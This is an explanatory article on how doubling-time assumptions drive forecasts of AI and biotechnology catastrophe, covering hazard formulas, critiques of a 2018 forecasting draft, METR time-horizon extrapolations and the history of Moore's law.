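# Doubling-time assumptions in forecasts of AI and biotechnology risk

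## What a doubling time is, and where the two-year figure comes from

Some forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology are based on the assumption that a dangerous technology doubles in power, or halves in price, at a steady interval. Forecasters often set that interval at about two years, by analogy with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years.

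The doubling time, written D, is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. For a falling price, D is the halving time. A quantity that starts at X₀ and grows at a continuous rate k per year is X₀e^(kt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(kt) = 2, so D = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. A doubling time of two years gives k = 0.347, which means growth of 41% a year. This is less than 50% because growth compounds, and 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. A price that halves every two years falls by 29% a year. If growth lasts, small differences in D lead to large differences in the quantity. In ten years, a quantity that doubles every two years multiplies by 32, and one that doubles every 18 months multiplies by about 100.

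Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the growth is superexponential, and no single doubling time describes it.

The hazard, or hazard rate, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that a catastrophe has happened by a given date. If the hazard stays at 1% a year, the cumulative probability is 9.6% after ten years and 50% after 69 years. A hazard rate has no upper limit, but a cumulative probability cannot exceed 100%, so it can double every two years only while it is still small.

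### The 2018 draft

Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin state the assumption most plainly in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, a draft from November 2018 that they later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. As a technology gets cheaper, they argue, more actors (people and organisations, which the draft calls "agents") can get hold of it. They set motives aside and suppose that every actor with access has some small yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, by malice or by accident. They think the worst danger comes from actors who take a calculated risk and underestimate the harm.

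The hazard is then roughly the number of actors times the chance per actor. In the base case, both stay constant at 100 actors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, which gives a hazard of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the cumulative probability reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years.

They then allow for growth. The number of actors rises exponentially because prices fall exponentially. Each actor also becomes more dangerous, because the technology can do more. Progress itself may speed up, which shortens the doubling time, and new types of catastrophic risk add to the roughly ten they count. By their figures, growth in the number of actors alone takes the cumulative probability from negligible to near certain in a few doublings. At two years per doubling, this happens over a "dangerous decade", which they thought could begin as early as the 2020s.

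They add that the model is not very sensitive to its starting values, such as the initial number of dangerous actors. A different starting value moves the decade earlier or later by some years but barely changes its length. If they are right, the doubling time matters most, since it determines both how long the decade lasts and how far a wrong starting value can shift it.

They allow that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible, and they expect most biological catastrophes to be of the smaller kind. Their preferred remedy is a global control system that would license a limited number of actors.

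The draft is unfinished, and it would be unfair to judge it as a published paper. It still contains its authors' queries to each other. In one, an author does not understand where the product sign in an equation comes from. In another, an author asks whether to add the separate risks together or multiply the chances of surviving them. Elsewhere, a row of question marks takes the place of an equation. In a note above the forum posting, one of Shovelain and Turchin explains that work stopped in 2018 and that AI and warfare with billions of drones now seem to overwhelm the other risks. The writer maintains, however, that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in accumulated risk still holds. That idea deserves more scrutiny than the state of the manuscript.

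### The grounds for two years

Shovelain and Turchin give three reasons for the two-year figure. They cite the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil's claim that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology all advance at close to the speed of Moore's law, with a doubling time of around two years. They also point to the falling price of DNA sequencing. Finally, they cite Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, as saying that the doubling time in electronics fell from three years at the beginning of the 20th century to two years by the middle.

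None of this establishes the doubling time very precisely. They acknowledge that sequencing improved faster than Moore's law, which supports a shorter doubling time. Elsewhere in the draft, they write that sequencing became tens of millions of times cheaper in two decades. Even a ten-million-fold fall in cost over that period is about 23 halvings, or one about every ten months.

The reference to Korotayev (2018), *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, is odder because the paper's main text contains no doubling times for electronics. Korotayev takes two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation and fits a curve to the rate at which they occur. Kurzweil used one of the lists, and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up the other independently. For Kurzweil's list, the rate is about 2/(2029 − t) turning points a year, where t is the calendar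 year. This gives one per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. The growth is superexponential because the rate doubles whenever the time left until 2029 halves. In 2029 the formula gives an infinite rate.

The fit is extremely close, though Korotayev says he has many complaints about how the compilers chose and dated their milestones. He also does not believe the formula's prediction of infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula of the same shape to world population, and theirs reached infinity on 13 November 2026. World population left that curve in the early 1970s, and its growth has slowed since. Korotayev expects technological development to slow in the same way and thinks the slowdown has already begun. A forecast of accelerating danger therefore cites his article as evidence of acceleration even though the article concludes that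 development is slowing.

The step from three years to two matches a much earlier claim by Kurzweil. In remarks printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said computing power doubled every three years at the beginning of the 20th century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He was measuring price-performance, the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy, rather than the number of transistors. Two years was his figure for around 1950, so anyone who accepts his series should start from one year or less in the 21st century.

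Shovelain and Turchin themselves quote several shorter doubling times as evidence that progress is accelerating. The table lists the rates in their draft and the growth each would produce if it continued.

| What grows | Rate in the draft | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, early 20th century | doubles in 3 years | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| Nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technologies | doubles in about 2 years | 1.41 times | 32 times |
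| Neural networks in the 2010s; DNA sequencing per dollar in the 2000s | doubles in 1 year | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| Performance of graphics processors ("Huang's law") | 4 to 10 times a year | 4 to 10 times | 1 million to 10 billion times |
| Computing used for neural networks | doubles in 3.5 months | about 11 times | about 20 billion times |
| Enrolment in machine-learning courses | about 10 times a year | 10 times | 10 billion times |

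Some of these rates cannot last. A course that began with one student and grew tenfold a year would need more students than there are people on Earth by the tenth year. The larger problem is that the rows measure different things. Shovelain and Turchin note that Huang's law, named after the head of the chip company NVIDIA, does not account for price. The 3.5-month figure has a similar gap, because the computing used for neural networks grows both when chips improve and when a company buys more of them. A company that spends ten times as much has not made the technology cheaper for anyone else. That difference is central to an argument about dangerous tools spreading to more actors.

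### Two forerunners

The draft builds on a simpler model that has no doubling time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asked how long a civilisation survives once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end it. He wanted to estimate a term in Drake's equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in space that might be sending signals. He assumed a fixed number of capable actors, E, each with the same fixed yearly probability, P, of bringing civilisation down. The hazard is then about E × P, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP), where the 0.7 is ln 2 again. If a million people each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, the hazard would be about 1% a year and the median survival time about 70 years.

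Sotos's paper appeared in a journal in January 2019. His own estimate for humanity was decades to centuries, but Shovelain and Turchin report it as hundreds to a thousand years, which makes his model look milder than it is. They object that technological civilisations keep developing, so a fixed E is unrealistic. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, though Sotos partly addressed it after review by adding a variant in which E grows.

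His result complicates the case for treating fast doubling as the main worry. If E × P is already large, a catastrophe within a lifetime is likely even with no growth. Rapid doubling matters when today's hazard is tiny and the forecaster still wants to show that a catastrophe is nearly certain within a decade or so. In both models, P, the chance that a capable person causes a catastrophe, is close to guesswork.

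The other forerunner is the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed as a joke in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Under this law, the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. His serious point was that more computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI without making it any easier to build a safe one. He offered no measurement for the 18-month period, which people commonly attach to Moore's law, as they do two years.

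Taken literally, the saying describes a threshold that falls by one IQ point every 18 months, not a quantity that doubles. But as the threshold falls, the number of people above it grows. If IQ follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering the threshold from 160 to 159 admits about a third more people. At that pace, the number of capable people doubles in somewhat under four years. Lowering the threshold from 130 to 129 adds about 17%, for a doubling time of between six and seven years. These doubling times are several times longer than the 18 months borrowed from computer chips, and they lengthen as the threshold falls.

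### Which quantity doubles

Every forecast of this type implicitly makes the same kind of conversion. Most of the evidence for a two-year doubling time concerns prices or output (how much computing or DNA sequencing people do). The prediction of a dangerous decade depends on a doubling in the number of actors or in the hazard itself. Capability, meaning what the technology can do, falls somewhere between these two groups of measures.

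Shovelain and Turchin attempt one of these conversions. They note that wealth in the United States follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people with more than a given sum falls as a power of that sum, and they take the power to be 1.59. Halving a price then multiplies the number of people who can afford the item by 2^1.59, or about 3. So if the price halves every two years, the number of potential buyers doubles about every 15 months. This conversion adds precision, but it suits only equipment that the rich alone can afford, because the 1.59 comes from research on the top tail of the wealth distribution. Once almost everyone can afford something, a further price cut adds few potential buyers. People who can afford a machine also may not be able to use it or want to.

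The link between output and capability can be much weaker. According to a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), computing power grew 60% a year, doubling every 18 months, for a roughly ten-billion-fold gain over several decades. The effect on society and the economy was far more gradual, because people do not value computing for its own sake and have to find ways to use it for things they do care about. The post is about human welfare, but somebody who wants to do harm faces the same problem of turning computation into results. If each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount of capability, then capability has no constant doubling time.

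Hazard is the product of the number of actors and the chance per actor, so the growth rates of the two add up. If both double every two years, the hazard doubles every year. If the number of actors doubles while better safeguards or policing halve the chance per actor over the same two years, the hazard stays constant. A two-year doubling time is therefore compatible with a hazard that grows rapidly and with one that stays flat. The forecast is undetermined until it specifies whether the doubling time applies to price (which halves), output, capability, the number of actors, or the hazard itself.

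## How the predicted date of catastrophe depends on the doubling time

The simplest way to complete the forecast is to assume that the number of actors doubles every D years and that the chance of catastrophe per actor stays fixed. Shovelain and Turchin start with this case, which has an exact solution.

### From a hazard to a date

Suppose there are a actors today, and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any one year. After t years there are a × 2^(t/D) actors, so the hazard is

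h(t) = pa × 2^(t/D)

The next step is to add up the hazard from today to some future year T. This total, the cumulative hazard H, is the area under the curve h(t):

H(T) = (paD / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

H can exceed 1, so it is not yet a probability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic study of rules for slowing AI development, gives the standard conversion: the probability is 1 − e^(−H). With a hazard of 1% a month, H is 0.12 after a year but the probability is about 11%, because the later months only count if the earlier ones passed safely. Putting the pieces together gives

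P(T) = 1 − exp[−(paD / ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1)]

Demographers use the same curve for human mortality, since adult death rates double about every eight years of age.

To find the date at which the probability reaches a chosen level P, set H = −ln(1 − P) and solve for T:

T = D × log₂(1 + H ln 2 / (paD))

The 2018 draft uses 100 actors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, so the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. If the number of actors doubles every two years, there are 3,200 after ten years and the hazard is 3.2% a year, but the cumulative probability of catastrophe is still only 8.6%. Six years later there are 25,600 actors, and the cumulative probability is 52%.

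Sotos had already derived an equivalent formula in an appendix to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. If T₀ is the predicted date with no growth and r is the continuous growth rate (ln 2 / D), the date with growth is ln(1 + rT₀)/r. With growth of 1% a year (a doubling time of about 69 years), a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. Even slow growth therefore makes the predicted date much earlier when the starting hazard is low.

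The doubling time affects the predicted date much less when the hazard is already high. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos supposes that 180,000 people know enough biology to create a civilisation-ending plague and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. If that number doesn't grow, the median survival time is 3.8 years. If creating the plague also required large sums of money, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could do it, the median would be 251 years. If the number able to create the plague doubled every two years, the median would fall from 3.8 years to 2.4 in the first case and from 251 years to 13 in the second.

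The formula assumes that actors behave independently and have the same p. Differences between actors hardly matter while every individual chance is small, because the hazard then depends only on the sum of these chances. Sotos points out that a person who acquires the technology in order to end civilisation is an exception, because that person has a p of 1 and one such person is enough to cause the catastrophe.

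### The base case

The table applies the formula to 100 actors, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Dates are in years from the start.

| Doubling time | 5% probability | 50% | 95% | From 5% to 95% | Actors at the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 96,000 |
| 1 year | 5.2 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 48,000 |
| 2 years | 8.5 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 24,000 |
| 5 years | 15.1 | 33.0 | 43.5 | 28.4 | 9,700 |
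| 10 years | 21.9 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 55.2 | 4,900 |
| No growth | 51 | 693 | 2,996 | 2,944 | 100 |

The fifth column gives the length of the transition window, the time in which the cumulative probability rises from 5% to 95%. With a doubling time of two years, the window is close to the draft's "dangerous decade". With a doubling time of half a year, it lasts less than three years, and with ten years, it spans two generations.

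The window between a 5% and a 95% probability of catastrophe barely changes when measured in doublings. A probability of 5% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.051, and a probability of 95% to one of 3.0, which is 58 times as large. When the starting hazard is small, the cumulative hazard doubles about once every D years, so a 58-fold increase takes log₂ 58, or 5.9, doublings. The windows in the table are slightly shorter, at 5.5 to 5.8 doublings, because the starting hazard is not quite negligible.

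When the number of actors grows exponentially, a wrong starting value has little effect on the predicted date. If *p* is really ten times lower, the number of actors has to be ten times larger to produce the same hazard, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings. At a two-year doubling time, the median moves by 6.6 years. A tenfold error in *a* has the same effect. With no growth, the same error would change the median from 693 years to nearly 7,000.

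Shovelain and Turchin estimated that changing p shifts the date by five years. They are right that the date depends much more on the doubling time, D, than on p. Raising D tenfold, from half a year to five years, delays the median date by 28 years. But the shift from changing p is small only when D is small. Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten, and at a ten-year doubling time, each factor of ten in p shifts the date by about 33 years.

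At a two-year doubling time, the median falls where the hazard reaches about 24% a year, whatever the value of p, so a smaller p requires more actors. Lowering p ten-thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to one in a billion, moves the median only from 16 years to 42, but there would have to be 240 million actors by then. The forecast stays insensitive to p only if the number of actors can keep doubling until the median date.

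### Errors in the 2018 draft

For a growing number of actors, Shovelain and Turchin plot the curve 1 − 0.99999^(x·e^(0.5x)), where x is the number of years. The formula contains two mistakes.

The paper says that the number of actors doubles every two years, but its formula, e^(0.5x), doubles every 1.39 years. Doubling every two years would be 2^(0.5x), which grows by 41% a year instead of 65%. The paper's table lists results at two-year intervals and counts each interval as one doubling, although the number of actors grows 2.7 times in each. It therefore counts five doublings in ten years when there are a little over seven.

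The other mistake is in the exponent, which should be the total number of actor-years, found by adding up the actors in each year. They instead multiply the final number of actors by the number of years, as though everyone who ends up with access had it from the start. By year 20 their curve has 22,000 actors, so they count 440,000 actor-years, when the correct total is 44,000. One of them asks in the draft why they cannot simply substitute the growing number of actors into the equation for a constant number. The reason is this overcount. The product sign that puzzled the questioner belongs to the correct version, which multiplies together the chances of surviving each year.

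In the paper's table, the probability rises from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years (truncated from 1.47% and 98.78%). Adding up the actor-years correctly lengthens this rise to 11.4 years, and using a true two-year doubling time lengthens it to 16.4, so the error in the growth rate accounts for most of the difference. The errors matter less to the headline claim, since the corrected rise from 5% to 95% still takes only about 12 years, compared with 7 on the paper's own curve. A "dangerous decade" is a fair description of the model with D = 2, if the rest of the model holds.

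The draft's dates are less well supported than the length of its window. The plotted curve starts with one actor, although the draft's example without growth has 100, and the table assigns the curve's tenth year to 2020. Shovelain and Turchin label the years as illustrative, so the table cannot support their suggestion that the dangerous decade might begin in the 2020s. Their curve reaches 50% after 16.7 years, whereas the corrected median starting from one actor is 29 years. The curve's figure is close to the corrected median for 100 actors, 15.8 years, but only by coincidence.

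The column for a world without progress also contains an error, giving a probability of 0.95 after 100 steps where the formula gives 0.095. As a result, the draft lists near-certain catastrophe after 200 years in one place and after 3,000 years, the correct figure, in another. The error makes the contrast between growth and no growth look weaker than it is.

The version in which each actor also becomes more dangerous has a more serious problem. Shovelain and Turchin reason that a growing number of researchers steadily shortens the technological distance to a catastrophe, and they set the yearly chance per actor at 0.0001 × e^(0.5e^x), an exponential inside an exponential. This rises about 6,000-fold in its first 2.9 years and then exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. Their draft includes a query about whether to write the function so that it cannot exceed 1, but they left it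 unchanged.

Their claim that catastrophe can become almost inevitable within a single doubling comes from this function. By the end of the second year, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is doubling about every ten weeks. They offer no measurement of danger per actor to justify such rapid growth, so the result reflects their choice of function and deserves no weight as a forecast.

### When more than one thing grows

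A more cautious way to include rising danger is to give it a doubling time of its own. If the number of actors doubles every D₁ years and the danger per actor every D₂ years, the two growth rates add, and the hazard doubles every D years, where

1/D = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂

If both double every two years, the median in the base case falls from 15.8 to 8.9 years, and the window shrinks from 11.6 to 5.8 years.

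If the price halves every D years, the number of buyers doubles every D/1.59 years under the draft's adjustment for the distribution of wealth. The next table shows what a two-year period implies under four interpretations of which quantity doubles or halves in that time.

| What changes every two years | The hazard doubles in | Median date | From 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors doubles | 2 years | 15.8 years | 11.6 years |
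| Price halves, tripling the number of buyers | 1.26 years | 10.8 years | 7.3 years |
| Number of actors and danger per actor both double | 1 year | 8.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Price halves, tripling the number of buyers, and danger per actor doubles | 0.77 years | 7.2 years | 4.5 years |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on "two years" and still differ by more than a factor of two on the time until catastrophe. The rows with the wealth adjustment also count every buyer as someone who could use the technology. If only a constant 1% could, the hazard would need 6.6 more doublings to reach the same level, or about eight more years at the faster rate. If that share fell as the market widened, the hazard would also grow more slowly.

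Safeguards that halve the chance of catastrophe per actor every D₃ years subtract 1/D₃ from the total. If the number of actors doubles every two years and safeguards halve the chance per actor every five, the hazard doubles every 3.3 years.

Gan measures safety research in these units. In his scenario, the most advanced AI model would have an unprotected hazard about 57 times the permitted level, so researchers would need to halve it 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its computing into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. These figures illustrate what a forecaster would need to know, but Gan fitted them to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and stresses that nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the hazard.

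### A ceiling on the number of actors

All these dates depend on unbounded exponential growth. Sotos included such growth in his own model but called it nonsensical over long periods, and on his chart he switched from solid to dotted lines once the number of actors had grown a millionfold.

A much lower limit than that can change the forecast. Suppose the number of actors starts at 100, doubles every D years and stops at 1,000. It reaches this limit after 3.3 doublings, and the hazard then stays at 1% a year. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a median of 69 years, so the growth period has little effect. The median is 70 years if D is half a year, 73 if D is two years and 79 if D is five years. A tenfold difference in the doubling time therefore changes the median by nine years, compared with 28 in the base case.

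With a two-year doubling time and a ceiling of 1,000, the probability of catastrophe reaches 5% after about nine years but takes three centuries to reach 95%, so the danger is also no longer concentrated in a single decade.

Shovelain and Turchin write that the probability would still grow very quickly if some of the exponential terms in their model were really linear. Whether it would depends on which terms are linear. Suppose the number of actors grows by 50 a year, so that it still reaches 200 after two years but does not keep doubling. The table compares this linear growth with exponential growth under several ceilings.

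| Growth in the number of actors, starting from 100 | 5% probability | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years, no ceiling | 8.5 years | 15.8 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every 2 years, ceiling of 100,000 | 8.5 years | 15.8 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every 2 years, ceiling of 10,000 | 8.5 years | 17.4 years | 40 years |
| Doubles every 2 years, ceiling of 1,000 | 9.2 years | 73 years | 304 years |
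| Grows by 50 a year | 12.5 years | 51 years | 107 years |

The first three rows have the same 5% date because the number of actors reaches none of their ceilings before then. Early growth in that number is therefore a poor guide to the later part of the curve. A forecaster who watched it double on schedule for six years could not tell whether the median was 16 or 73 years after the starting date.

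The realistic ceiling on the number of actors depends on what an actor needs. Sotos searched a biomedical database for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015 and found about 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If scientific training were the only requirement, the ceiling would be too high to matter in the base case, but the number of actors would also start above 100. If an attack also needed rare skills, money and a willing team, a ceiling in the hundreds or low thousands would be easier to defend.

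Economists have modelled hazards that rise slowly or level off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the economic gains from advanced AI against the chance of extinction, includes a hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, this hazard rises by the same amount in each period, as in the last row of the table. In another version, the hazard approaches a fixed maximum as the economy grows, which has much the same effect as a ceiling on actors. The choice between these shapes matters at least as much as the choice of D, and data on falling prices cannot show which shape is correct.

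### Risk by a date and risk by a level of technology

A shorter doubling time makes the predicted date of catastrophe earlier, but it also means that less catastrophe risk accumulates before technology reaches any given level.

Eight doublings increase the number of actors 256-fold. In the base case, if the doubling time D is half a year, this takes four years, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe by then is 17%. If D is two years, it takes 16 years and the probability is 52%. If D is five years, it takes 40 years and the probability is 84%. The probability is higher when growth is slower because the world spends more years at each hazardous level, and the risk accumulates each year.

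That is a property of the model and may not hold for real technologies. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates two sources of danger. "State hazard" builds up every month that an AI model of a given capability exists. "Step hazard" comes with each advance, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. During a full pause, step hazard stops building up but state hazard continues to.

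The draft's formula contains only state hazard. If all the hazard were step hazard, each doubling of capability would carry a fixed chance of catastrophe. The dates would then be exactly proportional to D, and the probability at any given level of technology would be the same for every D. Whether slower progress is safer therefore depends on which hazard dominates and what people do with the extra time. If they use it to build protection, the hazard at each level falls, and the percentages above for the longer doubling times are too high.

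### Uncertainty about the doubling time

Forecasters who are unsure about the doubling time, D, often calculate a single curve from a middle value. The result can be badly misleading because the probability of catastrophe is far from proportional to D.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to doubling times of half a year, two years and five years. By year ten in the base case, the probability of catastrophe is nearly 100% with the shortest doubling time, 8.6% with the middle one and 2.1% with the longest, which averages to 37%. A single curve that uses the average doubling time of 2.5 years instead gives 5%.

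| Year | Average of the three probabilities | Single curve with D = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 1% |
| 10 | 37% | 5% |
| 20 | 68% | 60% |
| 30 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The single curve understates the risk in the early years, when almost all of it comes from the chance that D is very short. Later it overstates the risk because it ignores the chance that D is long. Averaging the growth rates instead does not fix this, since it gives a doubling time of 1.1 years and a probability of 56% by year ten, well above the correct 37%. The forecaster has to calculate the probability for each possible D and then average those probabilities.

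Uncertainty about the doubling time, D, also lengthens the transition window. For the three doubling times taken separately, the windows are about 3, 12 and 28 years long. The averaged probability passes 5% in year 4 and 95% in year 40, a window of about 36 years. Predicting that catastrophe will almost certainly fall within a particular decade therefore requires confidence about D as well as belief in exponential growth.

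Survival is also evidence about D. If ten years pass safely, the forecaster can discard the half-year doubling time, because under the model's other assumptions almost nobody would have survived it. The two-year and five-year cases would then have nearly equal weight, at 48% and 52%, so ten safe years hardly help with the distinction that matters most.

### Reaching a threshold

Many forecasts of AI do not calculate a hazard. They ask when a system will reach some level of ability that the forecaster considers dangerous or transformative. With steady doubling, the answer is

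T = D × log₂(target / present)

A target 1,000 times the present level is about ten doublings away, which takes five years if the doubling time is six months and 20 years if it is two years. The time to reach the target is proportional to the doubling time, whereas a tenfold error in the target or the present level shifts the predicted date by about 3.3 doubling times.

The research group METR has applied this reasoning to its measure of AI ability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In a shorter account, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR noted that a tenfold error in the measurements would change the arrival date by only about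 two years. This follows from the rule above, since a tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. That factor is 1.2 doublings, which would move the predicted date by about eight months at METR's rate. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date by as much in a forecast of 12 doublings, and by more in a longer one.

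The reassurance only covers errors that affect every task equally. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If so, that would distort the doubling time itself. The present level may also become less certain. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

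The target horizon is usually the least certain input. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half of working time would be enough, while Lifland's central estimate was ten years. With a 2,000-hour working year, those targets are 10.0 and 16.3 doublings away. At the 4.5-month doubling time, this eightyfold disagreement separates the dates by 28 months, before their other adjustments. But their 80% range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts Lifland's target between 3.4 and 12.2 years away.

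### When each doubling is faster than the last

Lifland and Jurkovic also considered superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, the time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

T = D × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

As n increases, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds D/r. With D at 4.5 months and r at 10%, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 45 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, an essay by a computational physicist, points out that the date at which the curve reaches infinity therefore does not depend on the starting level or the target. A curve that started at a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach a target of a trillion years within the same 45 months.

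The table applies this to the two targets and adds the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

| Change in the doubling time | Target of 1.5 months of work | Target of 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
| No change | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 71 months | 168 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the eightyfold disagreement about the target changes the predicted date by less than eight months. The forecast is less robust than this suggests, because the date also depends heavily on r, the percentage by which each doubling shortens. If r were 5%, the ten-year target would be 51 months away, and if it were 20%, the target would be 22 months away. According to the critique, the original forecast fixed r at 10% with no allowance for error, even though r was one of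 its most influential numbers.

A superexponential curve that predicts an infinite horizon within a few years can't be literally true, so it can only be an approximation over a limited range. The usual argument for using one is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

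In the base case of the catastrophe model, with an initial doubling time of two years, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last reduces the median time to catastrophe from 15.8 years to 12.2 and the transition window from 11.6 years to 6.3. Constant and accelerating growth look similar in early data. Four doublings take eight years at a constant rate and 6.9 years with the acceleration, so even modest measurement errors could hide the difference until much of the window had passed.

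## The record of computer hardware since 1965

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. Gordon Moore was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. Beyond some number, the cost per component therefore rises. In 1965 that cost was lowest at 50 components per chip. The lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

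Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His figures don't quite agree, as Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004), since ten doublings of 50 components make 51,200, not the 65,000 he forecast. The higher figure fits a line that starts from a single transistor in 1959 and doubles 16 times. Moore also forecast that the cost of making each component would fall to a tenth within five years, which is 3.3 halvings, or one every 18 months. His forecasts for cost and component count therefore had different periods even in 1965.

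In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the growth since 1959 into its sources. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser, for a combined 640-fold increase. A further factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The 640-fold increase from size and density alone, over 16 years, works out to a doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than he forecast.

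The slower rate began earlier than Moore had expected. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, explains that Moore had counted on a new type of memory chip that failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. His forecast therefore had the right slope but overestimated the number of components. Mollick also found that Moore's famous graph has no points for 1965 to 1968, because Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make and there were none in those years. When his partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977, he left out that qualification, which made growth look more regular than it had been.

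Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months, although even the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote the most thorough history of computing costs, credits him with it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* connects the figure with David House, an Intel executive, while Halfhill thinks people split the difference between 12 and 24 months. None of the writers Mollick asked could trace its origin.

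### Transistors, speed, energy and cost

"Moore's law" now refers to at least four trends, which have had different doubling times. Most of the measurements come from two studies. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared about 250 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006, by the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard amount of computation. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) added measurements of electricity use.

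| What doubles | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips | 1959–1975 | 1 year | Moore |
| Transistors per microprocessor | 1971–2006 | 1.8 years | Koomey and colleagues |
| Transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | late 1970s to mid-1990s | 2.2 years | Mollick |
| Speed of a personal computer | 1975–2009 | 1.5 years | Koomey and colleagues |
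| Computations per unit of electricity | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years | Koomey and colleagues |
| Computations per dollar | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| Computations per dollar | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |

Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2004, though the exact figure depends on the choice of chip. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had about 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its largest in 2004, a version of the Itanium 2, had 592 million. That is a ratio of about 263,000, or 18.0 doublings in 33 years, which gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. However, the Itanium 2 sold for $4,226, and much of its transistor count was built-in memory. An ordinary Pentium 4 from the same year had 125 million transistors, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

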